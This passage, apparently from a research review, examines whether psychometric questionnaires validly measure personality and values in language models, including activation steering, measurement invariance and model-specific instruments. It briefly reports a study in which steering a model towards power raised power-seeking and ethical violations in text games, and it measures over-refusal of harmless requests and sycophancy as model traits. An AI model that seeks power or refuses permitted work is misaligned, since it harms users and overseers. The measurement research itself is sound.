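In separate conversations, the last term is zero. In a single conversation, it includes any tendency of the model to match its earlier answers, which can make the items look more closely related. For Llama 2, Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 with all the items in one conversation and 0.85 with separate conversations. For GPT-4, it hardly changed (0.92 and 0.90).

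Correlations measured across personas depend on which personas are in the sample. Costa and colleagues singled out three of their 100 personas for how much they changed the models' moral profiles. One raised authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and the third lowered most foundations. A sample with many personas like the first would make authority and purity look closely related. A sample with many like the second would link loyalty with fairness, which belong to different clusters in people, and one with many like the third would make nearly all the foundations rise and fall together.

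Letting a model generate the personas doesn't give a representative sample either. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), the personas came mainly from North America and Europe, and the most common country was the United States.

A single detail in a persona can also lead a model to assume others. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, point out that telling a model it is 65 may make it assume retirement, poorer health or a different income. Similarly, a prompt meant to raise tradition might make a model answer as someone older and more religious. Several constructs would then change together, and their correlation would partly reflect the model's stereotype of traditional people.

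Different models can also serve as respondents, but correlations across them reflect differences between models rather than the effects of steering. In Meyer and colleagues' study of 56 models, most of the differences in personality scores came from response bias. Most studies also include too few models. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 50 independent units. With 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a false alarm rate of 5 per cent has a rate of 8 to 12 per cent.

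Repeated runs don't solve the shortage, because answers from the same persona or model resemble each other. If each persona answers n times and its answers correlate at ρ, the number of questionnaires overstates the effective sample size by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Costa and colleagues collected 1,000 questionnaires per model, ten from each persona. If the correlation between questionnaires from the same persona were 0.9, the design effect would be 9.1, and the 1,000 questionnaires would carry about as much information as 110 independent ones.

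### The Big Five in 2023

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using 100 personas. The inventory measures five broad personality traits, and in people, the items for each trait form a distinct group. The items did not separate cleanly into these groups in any of the models.

The researchers also used the comparative fit index (CFI) to measure how well the expected structure reproduced the correlations between items. A perfect fit scores 1, and the conventional minimum is 0.95. With one factor per trait, the fit was poor for both GPT-4 (0.78) and people (0.79). When the researchers divided each trait into its three published parts (for extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy), the human fit rose to 0.90, while GPT-4's fell to 0.55. Adding a factor for the habit of agreeing brought the human fit close to 0.95,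 but the calculation produced no solution for any of the language models.

Sühr and colleagues therefore did not test loadings and intercepts, since comparing a structure's parameters makes little sense if the structure doesn't fit. Their sample of 100 was small for a 60-item questionnaire, and the language models they tested are now mainly of historical interest.

### Digital twins and the items that match

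Zhang and Ma tested newer models as digital twins, which are models prompted with information about a real person and asked to answer as that person. The information came from a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had answered hundreds of questions. Zhang and Ma then compared the twins' answers to the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) with the real people's answers.

They treated the questionnaire as a network in which the link between two items shows how strongly the two are related after accounting for all the other items. Configural invariance requires the items to form the same clusters in both groups. Metric invariance requires each item's network loading, which is the total strength of its links within its cluster, to match across the groups.

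The results on the first requirement were better than in 2023. Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected clusters under all seven input conditions, which differed in the information given to the model. gpt-oss-120b did so under four conditions, DeepSeek V4-Flash under three and Qwen 3.5 Plus under one.

None of them met the second requirement. The table gives the number of items whose loadings did not differ significantly from the human loadings. The decision tasks are classic experiments on judgement. r is the correlation between the additional measures and the Big Five traits.

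| Information about the person | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 17 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Decision tasks | 20 | 20 | 17 | – |
| Demographics and decision tasks | 17 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Both, plus all psychological measures | 9 | 15 | 16 | 9 |
| Both, plus measures with r above 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Both, plus measures with r below 0.5 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 13 |
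| Both, plus measures with r below 0.3 | 17 | 19 | 13 | 16 |

Qwen has no figure for decision tasks alone because it failed the first requirement on those tasks. Before some of the other comparisons, Zhang and Ma had to drop up to nine unstable items, mostly for Qwen.

Richer information made the twins better at predicting people's answers but did not bring their loadings closer to the human ones. When Gemma was given all the psychological measures, the number of items whose loadings matched the human ones fell from 17 to 9. Of the 35 that differed, 25 had stronger loadings in the twins. A possible reason is that the model infers from the profile that someone is, say, anxious and then answers every item about anxiety accordingly, while the real person is less consistent. A detailed steering prompt could have the same effect. If loadings are higher in the steered model than in people, a researcher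 who assumes the human loadings will overestimate how far the construct has moved.

The counts don't measure how large the differences are. With about 2,000 respondents, even a difference of 0.05 in an item's loading could be statistically significant, but some differences were about 0.3. Zhang and Ma repeated the comparison with another personality inventory and 702 people, and fewer than half the items differed, perhaps partly because small differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample. The human answers to that inventory didn't form five clean clusters either.

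### Why nobody compared the intercepts

Zhang and Ma chose the network method partly because it doesn't test intercepts. The twins' answers varied less than people's, and Zhang and Ma argue that this would make a scalar test fail almost automatically. Suppose people average 4 on one item and 2 on another, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the twins' answers are half as far from the midpoint, they average 3.5 and 2.5. One average is lower than people's and the other is higher, so a difference in ξ can't explain both if the items are keyed in the same direction.

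Zhang and Ma attribute such a failure to how the twins generate answers, which doesn't necessarily mean that the twins interpret the items differently. This is a good reason to use another method for studying how traits relate. But comparing a steered model's average with a human one requires the intercepts to match, whatever the reason for the mismatch.

Human data can partly correct the problem. Zhang and Ma used some of the participants' real answers to estimate a separate correction for each item. These corrections removed most of the differences in average trait scores among the remaining participants, but they hardly helped the twins predict who would score higher on a particular item. A similar correction might help place a steered model on a human scale, provided the researcher re-estimates it after steering.

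### Matching averages, different structure

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared real and simulated answers to a questionnaire with four subscales. Typical scores did not differ significantly on any subscale, so the simulated answers would have passed a comparison of averages. But they differed markedly from the real answers in how much they varied, and the expected four-factor structure fitted the combined data so poorly that the test of measurement invariance failed at the configural level.

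In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a much broader audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement at work and performance. The original survey had 263 respondents. The models usually got the direction of relationships right, such as whether more engaged employees performed better, but their answers were too coherent and varied too little. The standard deviation of a single respondent's answers averaged 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for people.

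The audit combined several kinds of similarity into one score, with a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the people whose profiles the models had received scored 0.89. A statistical simulation with no language model scored 0.82, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the distributions and correlations in other employees' answers to the same questions. Still, giving the models examples of real answers did not close the gap, and neither did telling them to avoid the biases.

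Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the models' loadings on the work engagement scale with the human ones. For 10 of the 37 models, the match was no better than when they shuffled the items. This doesn't necessarily mean that those models' loadings differ from human ones. If all the items have similar loadings in people, shuffling them changes little, so even a model with human-like loadings might not match better than the shuffled versions.

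### What is known about values

These studies cover personality and work. No published multigroup test appears to compare people with steered models on the Portrait Values Questionnaire or the MFQ-2. The 19 values formed a recognisable circle in Rozen and colleagues' persona samples. This is some evidence of a similar structure, but it doesn't test whether the loadings and intercepts match those in people.

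Zhang and Ma provide some indirect evidence about moral language. They compared the words that people and three older models associate with moral terms, and found that the resulting networks shared fewer than half their words. The models' words still formed groups that resembled the human ones more than chance would predict. Models may therefore arrange moral concepts broadly as people do, while individual words, and so perhaps individual items, have different associations.

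The instructions can also change an item's meaning. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used questionnaires including the MFQ-30 and a Schwartz survey. One prompt told the model to answer as a typical human would. Another told it to look for something in its own experience as a language model that corresponds to the question, even if it differs in kind from human experience. With the second prompt, a model could interpret an item about obeying parents as a question about following its developer's instructions, and there would be little reason to expect the human intercepts to apply.

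### Is strict invariance necessary?

Researchers who compare countries disagree about how much these tests matter. In 2021, the political scientist Christian Welzel and others argued that the field overstates the problem of non-invariance. The sociologist Bart Meuleman and others published a reply defending the tests. Three of their disagreements also matter for models.

Welzel and his co-authors argued that correlations between items weaken when nearly everyone in a country answers close to the top or bottom of the answer scale, because there is little room for variation. A test can then fail even though people everywhere understand the items in the same way. This applies to models too, since Gemma's care score in the Norwegian study was close to the maximum even before steering. Meuleman and his co-authors replied that statistical methods for ordered answers can account for the limits of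 the scale. Those methods can be used for models too, but they can't recover differences between respondents who all give the highest answer.

They also disagreed about whether the items have to reflect a single underlying quality. Welzel's side treats a value index more like a price index, which combines the prices of bread and petrol even if they don't rise together. Meuleman's side found the case for this insufficient. Welzel's approach works for a steering target that is simply a list of positions, such as higher child benefits and less immigration. The score is then the number of listed positions the model takes, so the items don't need to correlate. But the score is no evidence of the model's positions outside the list, and people who steer a model towards benevolence usually want it to be benevolent in situations that no item describes.

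The third disagreement is about outside evidence. Welzel's side pointed out that national value scores relate to other features of countries as theory predicts, even when the items fail the invariance tests. Meuleman's side replied that such relationships don't prove that the scores are comparable. For models, the outside evidence is weaker. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Kovač and others that found correlations below 0.3 between models' expressed values and their behaviour in a donation task. Even a strong correlation could be misleading. Steering that makes a model more agreeable in general may lead the model to rate caring portraits higher and accept more requests for donations, without giving caring more weight against other values.

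Welzel's arguments therefore help most when the target is a fixed list of positions, or when the researcher claims only that steering moved the answers in a certain direction. Meuleman's objections are hard to avoid if the researcher claims that a model values tradition as much as the average Pole does, because the model's average and the Polish average must then be comparable.

### A test for steered values

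A researcher could run the missing test with existing human data. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, in which 50,116 people from 29 European countries and Israel answered the 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire in 2023 and 2024. That is about 1,670 people per country on average, enough for three groups of 500 in a typical country:

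1. The first group supplies its real answers to the value items.
2. The second supplies only profiles, made up of demographic details and answers to questions that don't measure values. An unsteered model answers the value items once for each profile.
3. The third also supplies profiles, but the researcher steers the model, for example towards conservation values.

Assigning people at random makes the groups comparable, and using different people in each group keeps the groups independent, which the standard tests require. The model should answer all the value items for a profile in one conversation, as a person does. Repeating part of the experiment with each item in a separate conversation would show how much of the correlation comes from the model's earlier answers.

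This short version has too few items to test all ten values separately. Conservation has six items and self-transcendence has five, so a structure with these two factors is a more realistic start. The researcher should first check that this structure fits the human answers and, if it doesn't, find a different one before adding any model to the comparison.

The next step is to require equal loadings in all three groups, then equal intercepts, and to measure how much the fit worsens each time. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* uses a common guideline for samples of more than 300, under which a requirement fails if the CFI drops by at least 0.010 and the RMSEA, a measure of misfit, rises by at least 0.015. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows a CFI change of up to 0.02 for loadings, so borderline results can depend on the rule. Splitting the human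 group at random many times and comparing the halves would show how large a drop in CFI occurs by chance.

If the loadings and intercepts match between the unsteered and steered models but not between the models and people, the researcher can report how far steering moved the model in the model's own units. To say how far the model is from the human average, the researcher also needs intercepts that match between the models and people on at least two items per factor. Meyer and colleagues suggest an additional run with the answer labels reversed on half the items, which would help detect a preference for high numbers.

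The result would apply only to the model, steering method and strength in the experiment. A small push along an activation direction may leave the loadings unchanged, while a large one may make every answer the highest on the scale. The researcher would therefore need to collect the third group's answers again at each strength, which requires another 500 conversations but no new human respondents.

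## Do different instruments agree about the same steered model?

Tests of measurement invariance compare people and models on one instrument. A researcher can also steer a model once and score it on two instruments meant to measure the same values. If a steer towards benevolence raises the questionnaire score but the model's advice becomes no kinder, the questionnaire is a poor measure of what the steer did. Agreement can also mislead, because both instruments may be picking up the same answering habit rather than the values.

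### The multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske (1959) address this problem by measuring several constructs (traits), each with several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. In this invented example, 100 personas fill in a questionnaire that measures two values and also write advice, which a judge rates for the same two values. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two values are unrelated among the personas. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

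| | Benevolence, questionnaire | Self-direction, questionnaire | Benevolence, advice | Self-direction, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, questionnaire | (0.8) | | | |
| Self-direction, questionnaire | 0.3 | (0.8) | | |
| Benevolence, advice | **0.5** | 0 | (0.8) | |
| Self-direction, advice | 0 | **0.5** | 0.3 | (0.8) |

The correlations in bold compare the same value across instruments. They should be higher than the correlations between different values on one instrument, and in this case they are (0.5 versus 0.3).

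The numbers follow from a simple model in which every score has a variance of 1, with 0.5 from the value, 0.3 from a bias towards high ratings on the instrument, and 0.2 from noise. Scores for the same value on two instruments correlate at 0.5 because they share only the value, while scores for two values on the same instrument correlate at 0.3 because they share only the bias.

If a second questionnaire with the same six-point scale replaces the advice, one bias affects both instruments. If the value supplies only 0.1 of the variance and the bias 0.7, scores for the same value correlate at 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 across instruments, which looks much better than 0.5. But different values correlate at 0.7, both within an instrument and across the two, so nearly all the agreement comes from the answer format. Checking the reliabilities would not expose this, because they are still 0.8.

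Centering would remove this bias because it affects every value equally. The scores would still reflect any tendency to endorse whatever sounds kind, which raises benevolence scores on both questionnaires without changing power scores. An instrument without a rating scale is therefore a better check on a questionnaire than a second questionnaire.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of measuring values on 35 configurations of open-weight models, 15 of them base models. Its results show how much agreement to expect before steering, since none of the models were steered. The study used 5,144 situations, including everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. Each model rated ready-made responses one at a time for similarity to its own thoughts, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, wrote its own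 answer, and filled in the PVQ-40. An automatic scorer identified Schwartz's ten values in the ready-made responses and the models' own answers.

The table compares the order of the ten values within each configuration. Many configurations are missing, mostly base models that did not answer in the required format.

| Methods compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
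| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.44 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| PVQ-40 and free answers | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

Ratings and choices agree best, but they also have the most in common. Both use the same situations, ready-made responses and value labels, so a mislabelled response distorts both profiles in the same way. The PVQ-40 and the free answers have different items and answer formats, so Chetvergov and colleagues expected a weak relation between them.

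The average profiles show where the PVQ-40 and the free answers part ways. On the PVQ-40, self-direction, universalism and benevolence come first. In the free answers, benevolence, security and conformity come first and universalism is ninth. Power is last in both. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 140, so the correlation between the two average profiles is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 140 / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.15

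Without power it would be −0.17, so the low rank of power is almost the only thing the two profiles agree on.

Universalism differs most between the questionnaire and the free answers. The scorer found it in only 4.5 per cent of the free answers, though nearly all of those supported the value. The PVQ-40 asks about universalism directly, whereas a dilemma about a struggling colleague gives a model little reason to mention nature or social justice. Universalism's low rank in the free answers may therefore reflect the dilemmas more than the models' values.

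The scorer also matters. When Chetvergov and colleagues used a different classifier for the scorer's final step, universalism moved from near the bottom of the ranking to first. If that were the only change in the ranking, the correlation between the average profiles would rise from 0.15 to 0.48. The second classifier also counts a value when the text criticises it, so its ranking isn't necessarily better. But the median of 0.04 depends on the situations and the scorer, so it can't be read as the general relation between the PVQ-40 and what models write.

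Two other results don't depend on the scorer. In the ten configurations that passed all the study's checks, the model typically chose the response it had rated higher in about 73 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. When forced to choose, models also strongly preferred their own free answers to the ready-made responses. A model can be fairly consistent in what it picks while its value profile changes from one method to another. Models could also prefer their own answers partly because of the writing style, which has little to do with values.

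### One set of directions, several instruments

For steering, agreement about changes matters more than agreement about profiles, because an instrument's constant errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, measured the effects of steering with several instruments. They collected models' replies to 26,334 real user queries and had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies by whether they expressed a given value. The steering direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations. For each value, they built an "intrinsic" direction from replies to the query alone and a "prompted" direction from replies written under an instruction to prioritise the value.

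They then scored the steered models in four ways:

- on the PVQ-40 and PVQ-RR, with the usual six answer options
- on the PVQ-40 with free-form answers, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10
- on Value Portrait, where the model rates how similar responses to real user queries are to its own thoughts
- on 2,973 written dilemmas, where GPT-4o-mini judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer expressed the value more strongly

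In the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds of direction raised the target values, on average, on all four instruments. The table gives the English results for the two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with each change also shown as a share of the scale's full range. The last two rows use only what is left of each direction after removing its overlap with the other.

| Direction | Six answer options | Share of range | Free-form answers | Share of range |
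|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | 37% | +1.03 | 10% |
| Prompted | +2.44 | 49% | +1.12 | 11% |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | 5% | +0.57 | 6% |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | 26% | +0.52 | 5% |

The full directions work in both formats, but the effect covers about four times as much of the scale with fixed options as with free-form answers. Part of this gap probably comes from tuning, since Han and colleagues chose a layer and strength that worked well on the questionnaire, within a limit on how much general knowledge the model could lose. In the last two rows, the prompted remainder looks more than five times as effective as the intrinsic one with fixed options, but about equally effective with free-form answers. A researcher comparing steering methods could therefore reach a different conclusion by changing only the answer format.

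On Llama 3.1 8B, the two formats sometimes disagreed about whether steering had raised the value at all. These are the average changes for the prompted directions:

| Strength and format | English | Spanish | French | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 2, six options | +1.73 | +1.35 | +2.12 | +1.36 | +0.43 |
| Strength 2, free-form | +0.45 | +1.10 | +1.42 | +0.41 | +0.76 |
| Strength 4, six options | +1.02 | +1.33 | +1.81 | −1.71 | −1.10 |
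| Strength 4, free-form | +0.88 | +1.23 | +1.27 | +0.52 | +0.73 |

Doubling the steering strength turned the Chinese and Korean questionnaire scores negative, while the free-form answers still moved towards the target value. This may be because strong steering damages the model's use of the answer options before it damages the meaning of what it writes. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was even less consistent. Across five languages, two strengths and both kinds of full direction, the questionnaire and free-form results had opposite signs in 11 of 20 cases, though many of those changes were close to zero.

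Value Portrait and the questionnaire both use a six-point rating of similarity to oneself, so their agreement could partly come from the format. The dilemmas provide a more independent check because the steered model writes its own answer. But GPT-4o-mini judged those answers and had also sorted the replies used to derive the steering directions, so both steps depend on how it interprets each value. When Han and colleagues tested for this, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators 91.5 per cent of the time on 300 items. Several other judge models agreed with it only moderately on the dilemmas but found the same general trends.

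The averages in both tables cover only the value each direction was meant to raise, which is half of what Campbell and Fiske's method requires. Steering that made a model endorse everything would also raise the target value on every instrument. To rule that out, a researcher would steer towards each value in turn, record the changes in all ten values on two instruments, and check whether the target value rises most on both.

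A test with text-based adventure games comes closer to this. The games record how often a player seeks power or breaks ethical rules, so the model doesn't have to rate itself. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power raised its power-seeking score by 7 to 11 per cent and its ethical violations by 9 to 12 per cent, depending on the kind of steering direction. Steering it towards benevolence lowered power-seeking by about 3 per cent and violations by 8 to 10 per cent. The effects are modest but opposite, as Schwartz's theory would suggest.

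### Translating one framework into another

Researchers sometimes use answers to one instrument to compute scores on another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Have Values?* to compare 106 models with about 95,000 people. They mapped 242 World Values Survey items to Schwartz's ten values, giving each item a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for each value. A value's score is the weighted sum of the answers.

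One item can count towards several values, which creates correlations whatever the respondents think. Suppose two values have n items each and share m of them with the same sign. If all the answers are unrelated and vary equally, the two scores still correlate at

r = m/n

If two values are each scored from 20 items and share 5 of them, the overlap alone gives a correlation of 0.25, or −0.25 if the shared items have opposite signs. A translator who knows Schwartz's theory may well give neighbouring values the same items and opposed values the same items with opposite signs. The translated scores will then show some of Schwartz's circular structure even if the answers don't.

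Assigning survey items to values also takes judgement. Someone who calls friends very important may mean loyalty to people close to them, which is benevolence, or having fun with them, which is closer to hedonism. The survey question doesn't distinguish the two, so no choice of weights can recover the difference.

Researchers can test a translation on human data before applying it to a model. In the world average that Zhang and colleagues report, power ranks second of the ten values, behind universalism. On Schwartz's own questionnaire, people rank power last. The two samples differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap, so probably either the translated power score measures something other than power, or the scores for different values are not on a common scale.

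Some of the translated scores also seem to rest on very few items. When Zhang and colleagues steered two small models with prompts, reasoning and further training, every change they report for stimulation was a multiple of one eighth, and every change for power was within 0.005 of a multiple of one sixth. This pattern would be expected if one changed answer moved the score by a full eighth or sixth. The other values show no such steps. If so few items determine the stimulation score, this matters for their main findings, because stimulation ranked first for nine of the 12 models they class as closed-source. It ranked sixth in STONIC's average PVQ-40 profile, although the models were different.

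Translating scores between Schwartz's values and moral foundations is even riskier, because the two sets aren't the same constructs under different names. Their definitions suggest that care and fairness should rise with benevolence and universalism, while loyalty, authority and purity should rise with tradition, conformity and security. If a steer towards tradition raises the care score more than the authority score, at least one of the instruments is probably measuring something other than its construct. But these relations should be weaker than those between two measures of the same value. A person can want a safe country and not care about chastity, so a high security score can't substitute for a purity score.

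### When is disagreement a fault?

Random error limits how well two instruments can agree. If each has a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are independent, their scores will correlate at no more than 0.6 even when they measure exactly the same thing. A researcher should therefore run each instrument more than once before concluding that the two disagree.

Beyond that limit, disagreement is a fault when both scores are supposed to support the same claim. In the Chinese results for Llama, for example, both formats used Schwartz's portraits with the same steer, yet one score fell by 1.71 points while the other rose. At least one of these scores therefore doesn't measure how the model's values changed.

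A model, like a person, can rate both honesty and kindness highly and still choose kindness when the two conflict. Averaging its ratings with its choices would hide the difference between the values it endorses and the one it puts first.

Moral questionnaires and moral vignettes raise the same issue. The MFQ-2 uses general statements, while the Moral Foundations Vignettes describe someone breaking a moral rule and ask how wrong the act is. Suppose a steer towards loyalty raises the MFQ-2 loyalty score by a point and leaves care unchanged, but lowers the vignette ratings by 0.3 points for disloyal acts and 0.8 for cruel ones. The steer has probably made the model more lenient in general, but the model still judges disloyalty more harshly relative to cruelty than it did before. If neither vignette rating changes, the model endorses loyalty more as a principle but doesn't apply it when judging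 people. The loyalty scores alone would not be enough to tell these explanations apart, so the comparison needs a second foundation.

When instruments disagree, the one closest to the model's intended use should count most. For a model that gives advice, that means scoring its written advice with a scorer checked against human readers. The questionnaire is still useful for comparing the target with human data, but a higher questionnaire score is weak evidence of better advice if the written answers don't change.

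## Would instruments built for models do better?

Most of the questionnaires in steering studies come from psychologists and political scientists, who designed them only for people. Some researchers now want to replace them with tests designed for models. A replacement would have to measure models better and still let people say what they want from a model.

### The case against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues start from how psychologists build a test. Psychologists pick a kind of behaviour, propose a few traits that might explain it, and write items for a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. They collect answers from a sample of that population, check that each item reflects its intended trait, drop the items that fail, and test the rest on new people. They use the scores to predict behaviour only after these steps, and only in the same population.

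Sühr and colleagues see two ways this process can fail for a model. The items may relate to the traits differently than they do in people, which would violate measurement invariance. The traits may also be the wrong ones, because the theory behind them summarises the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* gives some support to the second concern. Across 50 models and 45 human questionnaires, one dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation between models. Questionnaires meant to measure many human qualities may therefore mostly separate models along a few dimensions.

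The position paper uses a strict definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and others. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. By this definition, a benevolence score can't be valid for a model that has no benevolence, however consistent its answers are.

Their worked example is less convincing. In people, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explains 36 per cent of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait explains about 6 per cent. But these runs all used the same prompt, which tends to give low loadings whatever the item measures, and 18 of the 60 items got the same answer in every run.

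Sühr and colleagues admit that the replacement tests don't have firm foundations yet. A test needs a population, and it is unclear what that would be for language models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. One advantage of testing models rather than people is that researchers can alter a model's weights, training data or context and see whether the score changes as the theory predicts.

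### Why human terms are hard to give up

A test of a dimension that exists only for models could be valid and still be useless for steering a model towards a person's values, because people state steering targets in human terms. Someone can say that family matters more to them than success, and can fill in a questionnaire that shows it, but they can't say where they stand on a dimension that doesn't apply to people.

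A score can also be useful without showing that a model has values. If a higher benevolence score reliably goes with advice that readers find kinder, a researcher can use the score to choose between two steering methods. Sühr and colleagues accept a similar argument for benchmarks, which can rank models without measuring anything like intelligence. But the argument only works if someone has checked the link between the score and the advice.

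In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) argues that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the questionnaire, and that stronger interpretations need more evidence. The table applies Lin's four levels to steering.

| Use of the model | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool | A model rates the values in another model's advice. | The ratings are accurate and don't depend on the wording of the prompt. |
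| Describing its behaviour | A steered model gives more benevolent advice. | The score measures benevolence, and the steer caused the change. |
| Simulating people | A steered model answers like Norwegians. | The answers also match the human distribution when the format or task changes. |
| Explaining human thought | A steered model weighs values as people do. | Its internal processes tell us something about human ones. |

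A researcher who reports only that a prompt raised a questionnaire score by one point needs a reliable score and a fair comparison. If the researcher calls the change an increase in benevolence, the claim moves to Lin's second level, which requires evidence about the construct. A score can therefore be useful with less validation than a claim about benevolence needs, but it still needs some.

Lin also suggests a compromise, the "computational analog", which keeps the role of a human construct without assuming a human mechanism behind it. For conscientiousness, this could mean well-organised answers that stick to the goal, without implying that the model has self-discipline. For benevolence, it might measure how often a model's advice takes account of the people close to the user, which most users would recognise as something they care about.

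### Value Portrait

Value Portrait keeps Schwartz's ten values but replaces the items. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built it because they distrusted the value labels in existing datasets. They asked people how similar some of the labelled texts were to their own thoughts, then compared these ratings with the people's own values. The comparison supported the labels for only 5 per cent of the texts from one dataset and 10 per cent from another, so a text that a labeller considers benevolent may not appeal especially to benevolent people.

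They built the new items in four steps:

1. They collected questions that people had asked chatbots, Reddit posts about personal conflicts and letters to the advice column Dear Abby, and kept 104 of them.
2. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each, which gave 520 pairs of a question and a reply.
3. A total of 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, from 1 to 6, and then filled in the PVQ-21. Each reply received about 46 ratings.
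4. The researchers correlated the ratings of each reply with the raters' scores on each value. A reply counts towards a value if the correlation is at least 0.3 and statistically significant.

A model then rates the same replies under six prompts, three of which reverse the answer options. Its score for a value is the centred average of its ratings of the replies that count towards that value.

The cut-off of 0.3 lets through many correlations that could be due to chance. Of the 5,200 correlations between 520 replies and ten values, 549 passed, including negative ones. In samples of 46, about 4 per cent of correlations would be at least 0.3 from zero even if the replies were unrelated to the values, so chance alone would produce about 220.

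Song and colleagues later ran a check which suggests that the rest carry a real but weak signal. They repeatedly chose the items using four fifths of the participants and tested them on the remaining fifth. Grouping the replies by value explained 8.4 per cent of the variation in the remaining fifth's average ratings, compared with 2.3 per cent by chance. When they used the probability that a model would write each reply, the grouping explained no more than chance.

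Value Portrait removes one weakness of the older questionnaires. Models usually identified which value a PVQ-40 item measures (a recognition score of 0.69 out of 1), but rarely did so for Value Portrait items (0.09). A model is therefore less likely to score well on Value Portrait by recognizing the value in the wording.

Response bias is still a problem. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.76 and 0.96 across 44 models, but this doesn't rule out response bias because every item is keyed in the same direction. Song and colleagues count 286 positive links between replies and values, so the other 263 or so are presumably negative. People who hold the value dislike the replies in those negative links, so these replies could serve as the reverse-keyed items that Schwartz's questionnaires lack.

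In a short steering test, prompting GPT-4o for benevolence raised its benevolence score by only 0.11 but its security score by 1.08. Han and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't understand benevolence well. The test items could also explain the result, since some of their links to values are probably due to chance.

A person can set a target for Value Portrait by filling in the PVQ-21, but the two sets of scores aren't on a common scale. Each participant rated only about 35 of the 520 replies, so no participant has a complete profile. Value Portrait reports that GPT-4o exaggerates political differences, with its left-wing persona scoring 0.74 points higher on hedonism than its right-wing one, against a gap of 0.03 between real groups. The human figure comes from a different questionnaire, so the two gaps can't be compared directly. A user could avoid this problem by rating the replies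 directly. Most people would also recognise a target as their own if they set it by choosing the answers they would have given to real questions.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) describes a method that scores the values in models' answers to open questions, without using ratings. Lin considers this approach more promising than human questionnaires, partly because it largely reproduced Schwartz's circle. But reproducing the circle is weak evidence, since the meanings of the words can produce it too. The method also relies on a language model to recognise values in text, and Han and colleagues found, when they checked older datasets, that such labels can be unreliable.

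### Five factors from models' own answers

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) started from model behaviour rather than human values. He listed 12 kinds of behaviour on which models differ, such as agreeing with users too readily and refusing harmless requests, and wrote 300 items about them. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 items that used a rating scale produced five factors, which 100 of the items measure.

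To compare these self-descriptions with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
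| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Acts cautiously and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Gives original and confident opinions | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

This instrument is excellent by the usual internal standards. Every factor had an alpha of at least 0.93, and all five reappeared in the second half of the runs. But those runs came from the same 25 models, so the reappearance mainly shows that the models respond consistently across runs. Leaving out one developer at a time was a harder test. Most of the structure held, although verbosity changed a lot without OpenAI's models.

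The models' self-descriptions barely predicted how people rated their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low average. With only 25 models, results for single factors are less certain, and the interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47.

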